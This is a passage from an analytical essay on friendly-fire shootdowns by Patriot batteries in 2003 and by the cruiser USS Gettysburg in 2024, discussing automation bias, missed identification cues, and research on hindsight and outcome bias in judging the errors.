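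Interference would also undermine the crews' main reason for confidence. Central Command found that the matching reports had made the two batteries and the command center "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Suppose one battery's report multiplies the odds of a real missile by ten. Two such reports would multiply the odds by 100 if they were independent. If both reports came from the same interference, or if the first crew influenced the second, the second report would add little or nothing.

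Rules protecting aircraft could not help once the computer had labeled an aircraft as a missile. A Patriot commander said in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* that a crew was not allowed to engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor, even if its IFF had failed. That rule works only if the crew knows the target is an aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi ones were flying, but the crews thought they were shooting at missiles.

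Coyle wanted much more restrictive rules of engagement if Patriot could not tell missiles from aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that in 1991 the batteries had been on "weapons hold", the strictest setting, and fired on no allied aircraft. But weapons hold still allows self-defense, and the false missile appeared to be heading for Echo Battery, so that setting alone would probably not have saved White.

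### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board's task force identified three weaknesses, and the two losses illustrate them in different ways.

The first was IFF. The board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed Mode 4, and recommended repairing it and adding other protection, such as safe return corridors. A missing reply was central to the Tornado's loss, but published accounts do not establish that the F/A-18's transponder failed. If the track was a ghost, a working transponder might not have helped, because the reply would have been linked to the aircraft's own track.

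The second problem was poor situational awareness across the air defense system. The board found that the necessary links between Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Commanders tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched tracks.

The battery that hit the Tornado was alone in this way. Echo, however, was connected to its battalion and, through it, to another battery, and these connections spread the mistake. Better links among Patriot units would have had limited use that night, because the command center needed information from a different kind of sensor or from someone who knew where the Navy's jets were.

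The third shortfall was how the Army operated Patriot. The board described the operating protocol as largely automatic and wrote that operators had learned to trust the software. This protocol would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the crews faced nine missiles among some 41,000 friendly sorties. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new displays, software and training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army blamed 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles and said that some of the skills needed to track aircraft "have atrophied" in that time.

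Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles. In a nuclear attack, commanders would accept a high risk of error, and Safeguard intercepted its targets at the edge of space, where there was little to confuse with a missile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among ordinary air traffic. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed in 1991 because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage every step of an engagement.

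The board did not consider the whole system a failure. It judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. Restoring human control might therefore make Patriot less effective against missiles, and the board's public summary does not estimate by how much.

### Hawley's study of the crews

Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defense branch, requested Hawley's study in 2004. He wanted to know how operators could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent the summer and fall reading the official inquiries, interviewing people around Fort Bliss in Texas, and watching crews train and operate the system.

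The resulting causal model, as Hawley set it out in 2007, runs from design decisions to the crews:

1. Designers automated functions without considering the effect on human performance, and left operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody properly established what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
2. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach training or operating procedures.
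3. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, its units adopted the habits that the British board later criticized, firing early and trusting the system.
4. Crews practiced what the Army's investigators called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.
5. The crews then relied uncritically on the computer. Hawley calls this automation misuse and, more specifically, automation bias.

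Hawley's model ends with a bias in the operators, but he warned against blaming them too much. He thought the causes lay in earlier decisions by developers, trainers and commanders.

The test results are the strongest part of this argument because they predate the war and so are not a product of hindsight. Hindsight may still make them look more important than they did at the time. To judge whether developers should have seen the danger, one would need to know how often the tests produced misclassifications and how many other faults looked just as serious but never killed anyone.

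Hawley had also warned about automatic operation in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. A warning given before the war is good evidence against hindsight bias, but the public version of the paper dates from 2005, so outsiders can't easily check how specific the original was.

The study is weaker as evidence about what particular soldiers were thinking. Vane asked how the branch had got into a position where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, not for another reconstruction of them, and he already suspected "absolute trust in automation". The study largely explains where that trust came from and does less to show that it caused each shot. Hawley's 2007 report does not compare the crews that fired with any that held fire, such as Alpha's. It also says the Patriot crew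 that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, while the British board put the time at about a minute. The difference matters a great deal in judging whether the crew could have checked the label.

New evidence came in 2006, when the Army tested revised software and a new command arrangement with another unit. Hawley's team, which took part in the evaluation, found that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Different soldiers had made the same kinds of error, which makes it hard to attribute the errors to a few careless individuals. But the test unit was also badly trained, so the test cannot separate the effects of the software from those of the training.

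### Eighteen percent or one in 20,500

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two were fratricides, a rate of 18% that Hawley called unacceptable. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one in 20,500. The same two shootdowns can suggest an unsafe weapon or an extremely rare accident, depending on whether they are counted per engagement or per sortie.

Both are correct because there were so few real targets. Let F be the number of friendly sorties, f the chance that a Patriot shoots down an aircraft on any one of them, and M the number of enemy missiles that Patriots engage. The fratricide share of all engagements is then

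f × F / (f × F + M) = 2 / (2 + 9) = 18%.

If Iraq had fired more missiles at defended areas, the share would have fallen even if the crews and the computer had performed no better. The table keeps the number of sorties and the two fratricides fixed.

| Enemy missiles engaged | Fratricides as a share of engagements | Fratricides per sortie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 in 20,500 |
| 9 (the actual number) | 18% | 1 in 20,500 |
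| 90 | 2.2% | 1 in 20,500 |
| 900 | 0.2% | 1 in 20,500 |

There were about 4,600 friendly sorties for every missile engaged. If a track is equally likely to have come from any of these sorties or missiles, a "missile" label must be 4,600 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft to be right half the time. Patriot and its crews together did better. They fired on all nine missiles and on one in 20,500 friendly sorties, so a shot was 20,500 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly sortie. Dividing 20,500 by 4,600 gives odds of about 4.5 to 1, or nine to two, that a given shot was at a missile.

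With only nine real missiles, the error rate would have had to fall to about one in 450,000 sorties to bring the fratricide share below 1%. The Defense Science Board similarly noted that 60 Patriot units might have had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft. With that many chances, even a very small error rate could lead to a death.

A pilot needs to know the risk per sortie, but the average understates it for anyone flying near a Patriot battery, because many sorties never came close to one. The 18% is closer to what an officer looking at a missile symbol needs to know, which is how often such symbols are wrong. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on only two events. A standard 95% confidence interval for the fratricide share runs from 2% to 52%.

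A third figure, how often crews fired when the computer showed them a false missile, would be a better measure of automation bias. Nobody has published the number of false tracks on which a crew had a real opportunity to fire. Riggs wrote that there were hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, but the computer may have dropped many of these itself, and others may not have threatened anything the crews were defending. So if there were 200 and crews fired on one, they may have had no reason or opportunity to fire on many of the other 99.5%, and the low rate would not rule out blind trust.

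Other counts mix different kinds of event. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* gives three friendly targets in 12 uses of the system, or 25%. The three appear to be the two aircraft that Patriots shot down and the F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board also counted three fratricide incidents but made clear that the Patriot battery was the target in the third.

### Army and Navy practice

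The 2003 losses support CSET's view that an organization can create automation bias, at least in the Army's case. On the USS Vincennes, by contrast, the Navy left much more of the work to people.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Echo Battery, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong label | An operator who matched an IFF code to the wrong aircraft | The computer |
| People involved | A roomful of officers and operators | Two soldiers in a control van, and a battalion command center |
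| Last order or action before launch | The captain turned a firing key | The tactical director ordered the launchers to ready |
| Time available | About seven minutes from first detection | Apparently seconds after the second battery's report |
| How the mistake spread | Over a shared voice circuit | Through matching reports from two batteries |

On the Vincennes, launching a missile took several deliberate human actions, and the captain had already refused one request to fire. This arrangement prevented an accidental launch of the kind that killed White, but not a deliberate one based on false reports. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Army practice encouraged reliance on the computer than that Navy practice was safer overall. A fair comparison of safety would require knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each system tracked, and how many mistaken shots it fired,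 under similar threats.

The Army seems to have learned little from the Vincennes shootdown before 2003. Hawley reviewed 20 years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of it, although specialists had discussed it widely and Patriot had much in common with the ship's Aegis system. After the war, the Army tested a battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, which Hawley likened to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. He wrote that the Army was implicitly accepting that two people in a van could no longer conduct engagements by themselves.

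Adding people to a decision helps only if some of them have independent information. On the Vincennes, officers heard the same false report from colleagues they trusted. In 2003 the battalion's command center gave Echo's crew a second opinion, but it was based largely on data from the same kind of radar.

The Army addressed the accidental launch more directly with a simpler change, a control called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Hawley wrote in 2011 that it had the same effect as putting launchers on standby but without the drawbacks. It would have prevented the misunderstanding of 2 April, because making a launcher ready would no longer have caused it to fire, but a crew convinced that the missile was real could still have fired.

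### Bias or obedience

If Patriot crews trusted the computer because the Army told them to, they behaved differently from Skitka's students, who followed their automated aid despite her warning. An experiment on soldiers could separate the effect of instructions from the crews' own tendency to follow the computer by telling some crews to trust a system and others to doubt it. The cadets whom Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested are closer to the job than undergraduates, but they have not spent years absorbing the habits of Patriot units.

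Much of the evidence from 2003 suggests that the crews fired out of obedience. The Army's culture rewarded speed and trust, and Hawley thought that the crews in both losses did as they had been taught. It would be misleading to call this a bias in the soldiers if others with the same training would have done the same. On the night of 2 April, however, Alpha's officers held their fire despite orders to launch. The next day, according to Riggs, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command center. The crew had authority to shoot but did not trust the system enough to do so. Their training had not changed overnight, so experience could overcome it quickly.

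According to NBC News, Central Command concluded in its summary that soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. The summary did not explain what they did wrong, but a violation is hard to reconcile with a crew that simply did as it was taught. Launchers had been kept on standby for at most ten days in response to the Tornado's loss, so the soldiers may have had no practice in the correct way to take them off it. If so, the violation could be another result of poor preparation, but too little has been published to establish that.

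Arguments that excuse operators need testing as much as those that blame them. *What Operation Epic Fury revealed about air and missile defense*, a 2026 Defense Daily commentary, discusses a more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait. It argues that the Kuwaiti operators followed their procedures correctly and that the lack of a shared air picture caused the mistake. This explanation matches the Defense Science Board's second shortfall and may well be right. But even if the operators followed procedures, someone might have noticed the error, as Alpha's officers did when they paused before carrying out an order.

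The Army changed its training after 2003, and Patriot trainees now learn to question the computer's classification of a track. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when crews met situations they had not trained for. This suggests that obedience to the computer was not the whole explanation. Hawley blamed courses that were still too short and personnel rules that moved soldiers on before they became proficient. Crews who are allowed to doubt a classification still need to know the system well enough to recognize when it is wrong, and they need enough time to act.

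## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a later shootdown by the same type of ship

Early on 22 December 2024 (11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile in the Red Sea at a US Navy F/A-18F that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Within about a minute, it fired at a second. The Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, and it ran air defense for the carrier's strike group. Its crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel group in Yemen. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit it, and both survived. The second missile missed by about 100 feet.

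The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. Investigators under Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh found fault throughout the chain of command but mostly blamed the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

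### The hours before the launch

The fullest quotations from the investigation are in Seck, in *Five minutes of chaos*, and in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Together with The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), they give this sequence:

1. At about 5 p.m. the strike group launched an attack on Houthi targets. The Gettysburg had not taken part in the planning, and members of its CIC watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return.
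2. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., Link 16 was down. This is the data network that connects the ships and jets.
3. The Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Hodges, and he called his superiors to voice concern.
4. The defending jets received orders to return to the carrier. Around the same time, a new watch took over in the Gettysburg's CIC, and the crew reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land. The ship's IFF was malfunctioning, and so was the radar on the E-2D, the aircraft that watches the airspace for the group.
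5. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team took them for missiles.
6. Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. the ship fired twice. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

The strike group had faced a real threat, shooting down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, with more drones reported in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Business Insider reported some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

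### What the crew could and could not see

A friendly jet should have been easy to recognize because it answers IFF queries in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, and broadcasts its position and identity over Link 16. But crew members told investigators that the Gettysburg's IFF sometimes displayed old replies, left out Mode 5 replies, or failed to match replies with the tracks that the ships shared. According to TWZ, the watch on duty did not know that the system was failing that night, because the faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command.

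The Aviationist nevertheless wrote that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That claim is hard to reconcile with the faults the same article describes, or with what Navy officials told reporters. The officials said the IFF problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

If other ships had the same fault, it alone was probably not enough to cause a shootdown. More than 30 US warships had fought in the region, and Business Insider mentions only one other friendly-fire incident in that campaign. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American drone, but a malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it. The other American crews may have known about the fault and worked around it, or they may have had fewer friendly jets flying toward them during an attack.

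Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written months before the Navy released its findings. Unnamed informants told him that the software delayed Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports, and reports from the operators who identify aircraft by their radar signals. He says that no one had told the ship's crew about these faults.

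Eyer also explains why a safeguard failed. The missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before launching and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. But if the software delays the reply, the system treats a friendly jet as if it had not answered. The investigators confirmed that the ship had problems with IFF and with Link 16 position reports, so this part of his account is plausible. He also relays a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would put part of the fault on the aircraft.

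### Documented and inferred causes

Published quotations from the investigation support some causes much better than others.

| Factor | What investigators documented | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Failed equipment | Repeated Link 16 losses and IFF faults, and a watch team that did not know about the IFF failure | That the faults contributed to the misidentification |
| Rushed preparation | The ship operated with the strike group on seven of the previous 45 days, and a ten-day joint exercise shrank to two | That more joint training would have made the mistake less likely |
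| Expectation of attack | A Houthi attack earlier that night | That "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the watch |
| Command decisions | Two launches, and no cease-fire order from the strike group's staff for almost five minutes | That a prudent captain would have held fire, and that the admiral should have stopped the second shot |
| Trust in displays | The crew acted on "unknown" tracks while believing that IFF and Link 16 worked | That they relied on the ship's technology too much |

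The equipment faults are the best established, and they explain the misidentification fairly directly, because a working IFF would have identified the jets. A shortage of oilers on the US East Coast had also cut the joint exercise short, and one strike group official complained that they never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else. Eyer adds that the Gettysburg had done badly in its training before deployment, and was certified anyway because the Navy had too few such ships. The link between training and the shootdown is less direct, because other crews have presumably trained badly without shooting down a friendly jet.

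The psychological finding is the most tentative. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes it as something that may have reduced the watchstanders' understanding, and Business Insider reports that fatigue may have played a role. Fogarty was also cautious about stress on the Vincennes.

### The missed cues

According to the investigators, the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the jets were friendly (Washington Times, 2025). Some of the cues in this table come from the investigation and some only from Eyer.

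| Cue | Who had it | Did it reach the captain in time? | What it would have meant beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF was failing (investigation) | Crew members who had seen earlier faults | Apparently not, though there were hours in which to tell him | That a missing reply was weak evidence of a missile |
| Jets were still due back (investigation) | The carrier and its air wing | Apparently not, though the plan existed before the strike | That an unknown track near the carrier might well be friendly |
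| An earlier Mode 5 reply from the jet (Eyer) | An operator on the Gettysburg | No sign that it did | Almost conclusive, if the crew could link it to the later track |
| The jet's radar signals (Eyer) | Another operator on the Gettysburg | No; he reported them by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the computer | Strong evidence of a friendly jet |
| A radio call that the jet was friendly (Eyer) | Someone on the carrier | It went out on the air-defense circuit, but nobody acted on it | Strong, if the captain heard it and trusted the speaker |
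| "Blue tracks", marking a friend, on a supposed missile (investigation) | The strike group's military lawyer | Too late for the first shot | Good reason to stop and check |
| A call of "Stop shooting at us" (investigation) | Anyone listening to the voice circuit | Too late for the first shot, and perhaps for the second | Conclusive, if the captain heard it |

Using the Mode 5 reply would have required more memory and attention than the table suggests. According to Eyer, the operator received it before the helicopter landing. The crew then shut down a large part of the radar, and the jet later reappeared as a new contact. Someone would have had to realize that the new contact was the same aircraft. A crew that thought all its jets had landed had little reason to look for that connection, even though it looks obvious in hindsight.

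The two earliest cues required no such insight. Telling the next watch that IFF is unreliable and asking how many friendly aircraft are still in the air are ordinary duties, even when nothing goes wrong. Hodges had a particular reason to ask about the aircraft. He had objected to reassigning the strike jets, so he knew the original plan for getting them home had changed.

The investigation found that almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order, but the ship fired both missiles within about a minute. An order would have had to come almost at once to save the first jet, and within about a minute to prevent the second shot. The rest of the delay mattered mainly to the third aircraft. It still counts against the strike group's staff, because by then someone had asked the ship over the radio to stop shooting. According to TWZ, investigators also found that people ignored or did not hear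 calls to cease fire.

### Two false beliefs

Seck reported that investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. The crew also wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. A calculation with invented numbers can show how these two beliefs combined.

1. A missile never sends a friendly reply. If IFF fails to show a reply from a fraction q of friendly jets, a missing reply is 1/q times as likely from a missile as from a jet.
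2. If IFF misses one friendly jet in 50, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 50. If it misses half of them, it only doubles the odds.
3. Suppose that a crew expecting jets back would start with odds of 4 to 1 that an unknown track was friendly, and that a crew who thought they had all landed would start at 10 to 1 that it was a missile.

| | Crew thinks IFF works | Crew knows IFF is failing |
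|---|---|---|
| Thinks all jets have landed | 99.8% chance of a missile | 95% |
| Knows jets are still returning | 93% | 33% |

With these numbers, either false belief alone was enough to make a missile seem very likely. A warning about IFF alone would have lowered the crew's estimate from 99.8% to 95%, which would hardly have stopped anyone from firing. This is a reason to doubt accounts that say noticing one missed cue would have saved the jet, unless that cue directly identified it as friendly, such as a valid Mode 5 reply.

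### Was it avoidable?

Seck describes the investigators as concluding that the shootdown was "entirely avoidable", while Task & Purpose quotes the word "preventable". The investigators reasoned that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. This finding concerns what the group knew collectively, and it is probably right, because several people held pieces of information that would have stopped the launch if they had reached Hodges.

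Hodges may still have acted reasonably on what he knew. The investigators judged his decision against the "totality of information available" to him, but they also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. He may therefore not have known some of the information available on the ship. The principle of local rationality explains an action by what the person knew and attended to at the time. Applying it here would require a separate account of what his officers told him in the last minutes, and the published quotations give very little of that.

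Even a captain who knew both facts might have fired. Under the Vincennes calculation, a captain weighing the lives of a crew of two against an expected loss of 30 on his own ship could justify firing if the chance of an attack was only about 6%. For the best-informed crew in the table, that chance is 33%. But if Hodges had another 30 seconds to call the carrier, firing without asking was a poor decision at 33%, and perhaps even at 95%.

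So the criticism of Hodges depends heavily on how much time he had, and there is little evidence about that. According to TWZ, radar coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the engagements, which suggests he had little time to study the tracks themselves. The "time required" may therefore refer mainly to the preceding hours, when people could have reported the IFF fault and counted the returning jets.

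The investigators' reasoning partly supports this reading. When they call the decision imprudent, they cite the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency, and say the captain could have understood and mitigated both. This is a fair criticism of a commander, and it depends less on hindsight, because a captain should know the state of his IFF before anyone shoots. But it applies more to how he ran the ship over days and weeks than to his judgment when he fired.

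Eyer goes too far in the other direction when he calls the engagement "inevitable" once the software faults had coincided. He also writes that the ship might have averted it by following its own procedures, and that an operator could have stopped it.

### The five explanations

Automation bias fits this case better than it fits the Tornado's loss. The error was mainly one of omission, because the system failed to mark the jets as friendly and the crew did not question the missing information. Crew members had seen IFF fail often, so they had better grounds for doubt than the Patriot crew in Kuwait. But the watch on duty had not been told about the failure that night, which makes their trust in the system less clearly excessive. The screens also labeled the jets only "unknown", and it was people in the CIC who decided that they were missiles.

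Scenario fulfillment is a plausible explanation for the Gettysburg shootdown, but not a necessary one. It helped to explain why the Vincennes's crew contradicted their displays, but the Gettysburg's displays were wrong or incomplete. A calm crew with the same false beliefs might well have made the same mistake, although the earlier attack probably made the Gettysburg's crew more likely to believe they faced a missile.

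There is little sign of an aggressive command culture. Hodges's call to his superiors suggests a captain uneasy about a confusing plan, and the crew held fire on the third aircraft, though the published accounts don't make clear why. The failure to speak up is better documented. The Navy expects "forceful backup", meaning that people press a warning until someone responds, and investigators found too little of it. In Eyer's account, for example, someone on the carrier called the jet friendly once but didn't insist.

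The rules of engagement may have mattered a good deal. According to Eyer, ships defending the group under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". This rule puts the burden of proof on the aircraft, as Admiral Crowe did in 1988, and it is dangerous when the IFF equipment that supplies the proof is broken. A ship could keep the rule when IFF is working and require a call to the carrier when it is not, but that would only help a crew who knew about the fault.

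The tracks were probably ambiguous to someone looking only at the Gettysburg's screens, but they were not ambiguous to the strike group as a whole. In this respect the case resembles the loss of the Tornado.

### The organization and the watch team, 1988 and 2025

Fogarty explained the Vincennes shootdown mostly by what happened inside the CIC, while the Gettysburg investigators gave much more weight to the organization. They criticized the strike group's planning, training and staff, and found that its admiral should have intervened. According to Seck, the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote when he signed off on the report that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" in the group.

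The Navy's public summary goes even further in that direction. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to a lack of integrated training, forceful backup on the cruiser, and cohesion across the group. Only the lack of forceful backup concerns the watch team. The summary mentions neither the IFF failure nor the captain's decision.

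But the 2025 investigators were also harsher on the captain than Fogarty had been. Fogarty judged Rogers largely by what his officers had told him and concluded that he had applied his rules correctly. The later investigators judged Hodges by everything he could have known. Rogers would also have done badly by that standard, since the airliner's true altitude was on text displays a few feet away from him. Hodges might have been cleared by Fogarty's standard, depending on what his team told him before he fired.

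## Experiments on how knowing the outcome changes judgments of error

To decide what the captain of the Gettysburg should have known, investigators had to estimate how obvious the truth was before he fired. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people make such estimates once they know the outcome. Baruch Fischhoff began this work partly because of Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which he credits in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Her book described how people blamed the Navy commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals that were hard to pick out of the noise before the attack.

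### How likely the outcome seems afterward

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group did not learn the outcome. Each of four other groups read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four groups read a false ending.

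Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from students who did not know the result and 38% from those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, across six versions of the experiment, students gave an outcome a higher average probability if they had read that it happened. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students could not simply have been learning from history.

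Fischhoff also expressed the shift as a change in odds. For the British victory, the odds rose from about 0.51:1 to 1.34:1, a factor of 2.6. The factor averaged about two and was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft are unlikely, so judgments about them may be especially prone to this effect.

Two further experiments were closer to an investigator's job. In one, 80 students learned the outcome but had to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who did not know, a gap not significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the earlier experiment. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome. Students who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

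Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember their own judgments. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible events. The students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. The captain of the Sides may have misremembered his earlier confidence in the same way.

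Later research suggests that the effect is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). The d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The two results roughly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35. Suppose we randomly pair people who know the outcome with people who don't. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely in about 61 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

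The average for accident investigations may be even lower, since Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's original study, with 890 participants and a d of 0.60, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Knowing an outcome also does not always make it seem more foreseeable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), participants remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable than before.

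### Judging the same decision by its result

People can judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving twenty undergraduates the odds and asking them to rate medical decisions from −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable") to 3 ("clearly correct"). In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a man's heart pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good.

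Each student saw both versions of a case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably reduced the gap between the two answers. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

A reader might suspect that a physician whose patient died had overlooked something not mentioned in the description. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey had 40 students rate gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also gave a lower rating to a man who had kept the $200 if they learned that he would have won the $300.

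*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one version. The effect of the outcome on how people judged the decision (d) was between 0.77 and 1.1, two to three times the average effect for hindsight bias. Among people who said outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

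Professional experience does not remove the effect. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 practicing anesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that described the same care but changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, or the reverse. Reviewers were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the injury was severe. Hugh and Dekker (2009) point out in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that reviewers were also more willing to judge the care at all when the injury was severe.

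The anesthesiologists' work raises a question about how to judge the two missiles fired by the Gettysburg. The first destroyed a friendly jet, and the second narrowly missed another. If reviewers judged the second shot more leniently, they would need a reason other than the miss.

The newest of these experiments involved people who investigate accidents for a living. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three fictional hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation. Only the harm to the patient varied. On a five-point scale, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 on average when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Deaths also led more people to choose punitive recommendations:

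| Group | Little or no harm | Severe harm | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (100 people) | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Healthcare staff (71) | 13% | 13% | 25% |
| Patient-safety experts (41) | 15% | 12% | 24% |

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without eliminating it. Their evidence on punishment is thin, though, because the increase among experts was only from six people to ten. The differences between groups were larger than the effect of the outcome. The public rated staff responsibility at 3.67 and experts without a clinical background rated it at 2.66, a gap about four times as large as the gap between ratings when the patient died and when there was little harm. The choice of investigator may therefore matter more than the patient's outcome.

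Participants rated the incidents as highly avoidable, about four out of five, whether or not anyone was hurt. If people call almost any incident avoidable, then a finding that the Gettysburg incident was avoidable is weak evidence of how badly the ship's crew performed.

Research on automation offers less direct evidence. In the first study in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), 198 people read about driving mistakes that caused crashes. They blamed automated drivers more than human ones, and blamed both less in complex situations than in simple ones. Because every story ended in a crash, the study cannot show how much of the blame came from the outcome. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) concerns a situation more like Patriot's, in which a person supervises a machine and must take over when it fails. People blame such drivers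 even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. A Patriot crew with only seconds to stop an automatic launch could be blamed unfairly in the same way.

### Precautions that nobody took

Investigators of shootdowns also criticize people who made decisions long before the event, such as the engineers who left altitude off the Vincennes's large screens. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how hindsight affects such criticism. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to a half-hour hearing about whether a city should pay a bridge operator to watch for floods during the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million.

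American courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its cost, B, with the loss it would prevent, L, multiplied by the probability of that loss, P. The city should take the precaution if B < P × L. Here B is 100,000 and L is 1,000,000, so the city should take it if P is greater than 10%.

One group heard the evidence as a planning committee before any flood. The other two heard it as juries after a flood, with instructions to consider only what the city could have known. The judge also warned one of the juries about hindsight and asked its members to imagine other ways events could have gone.

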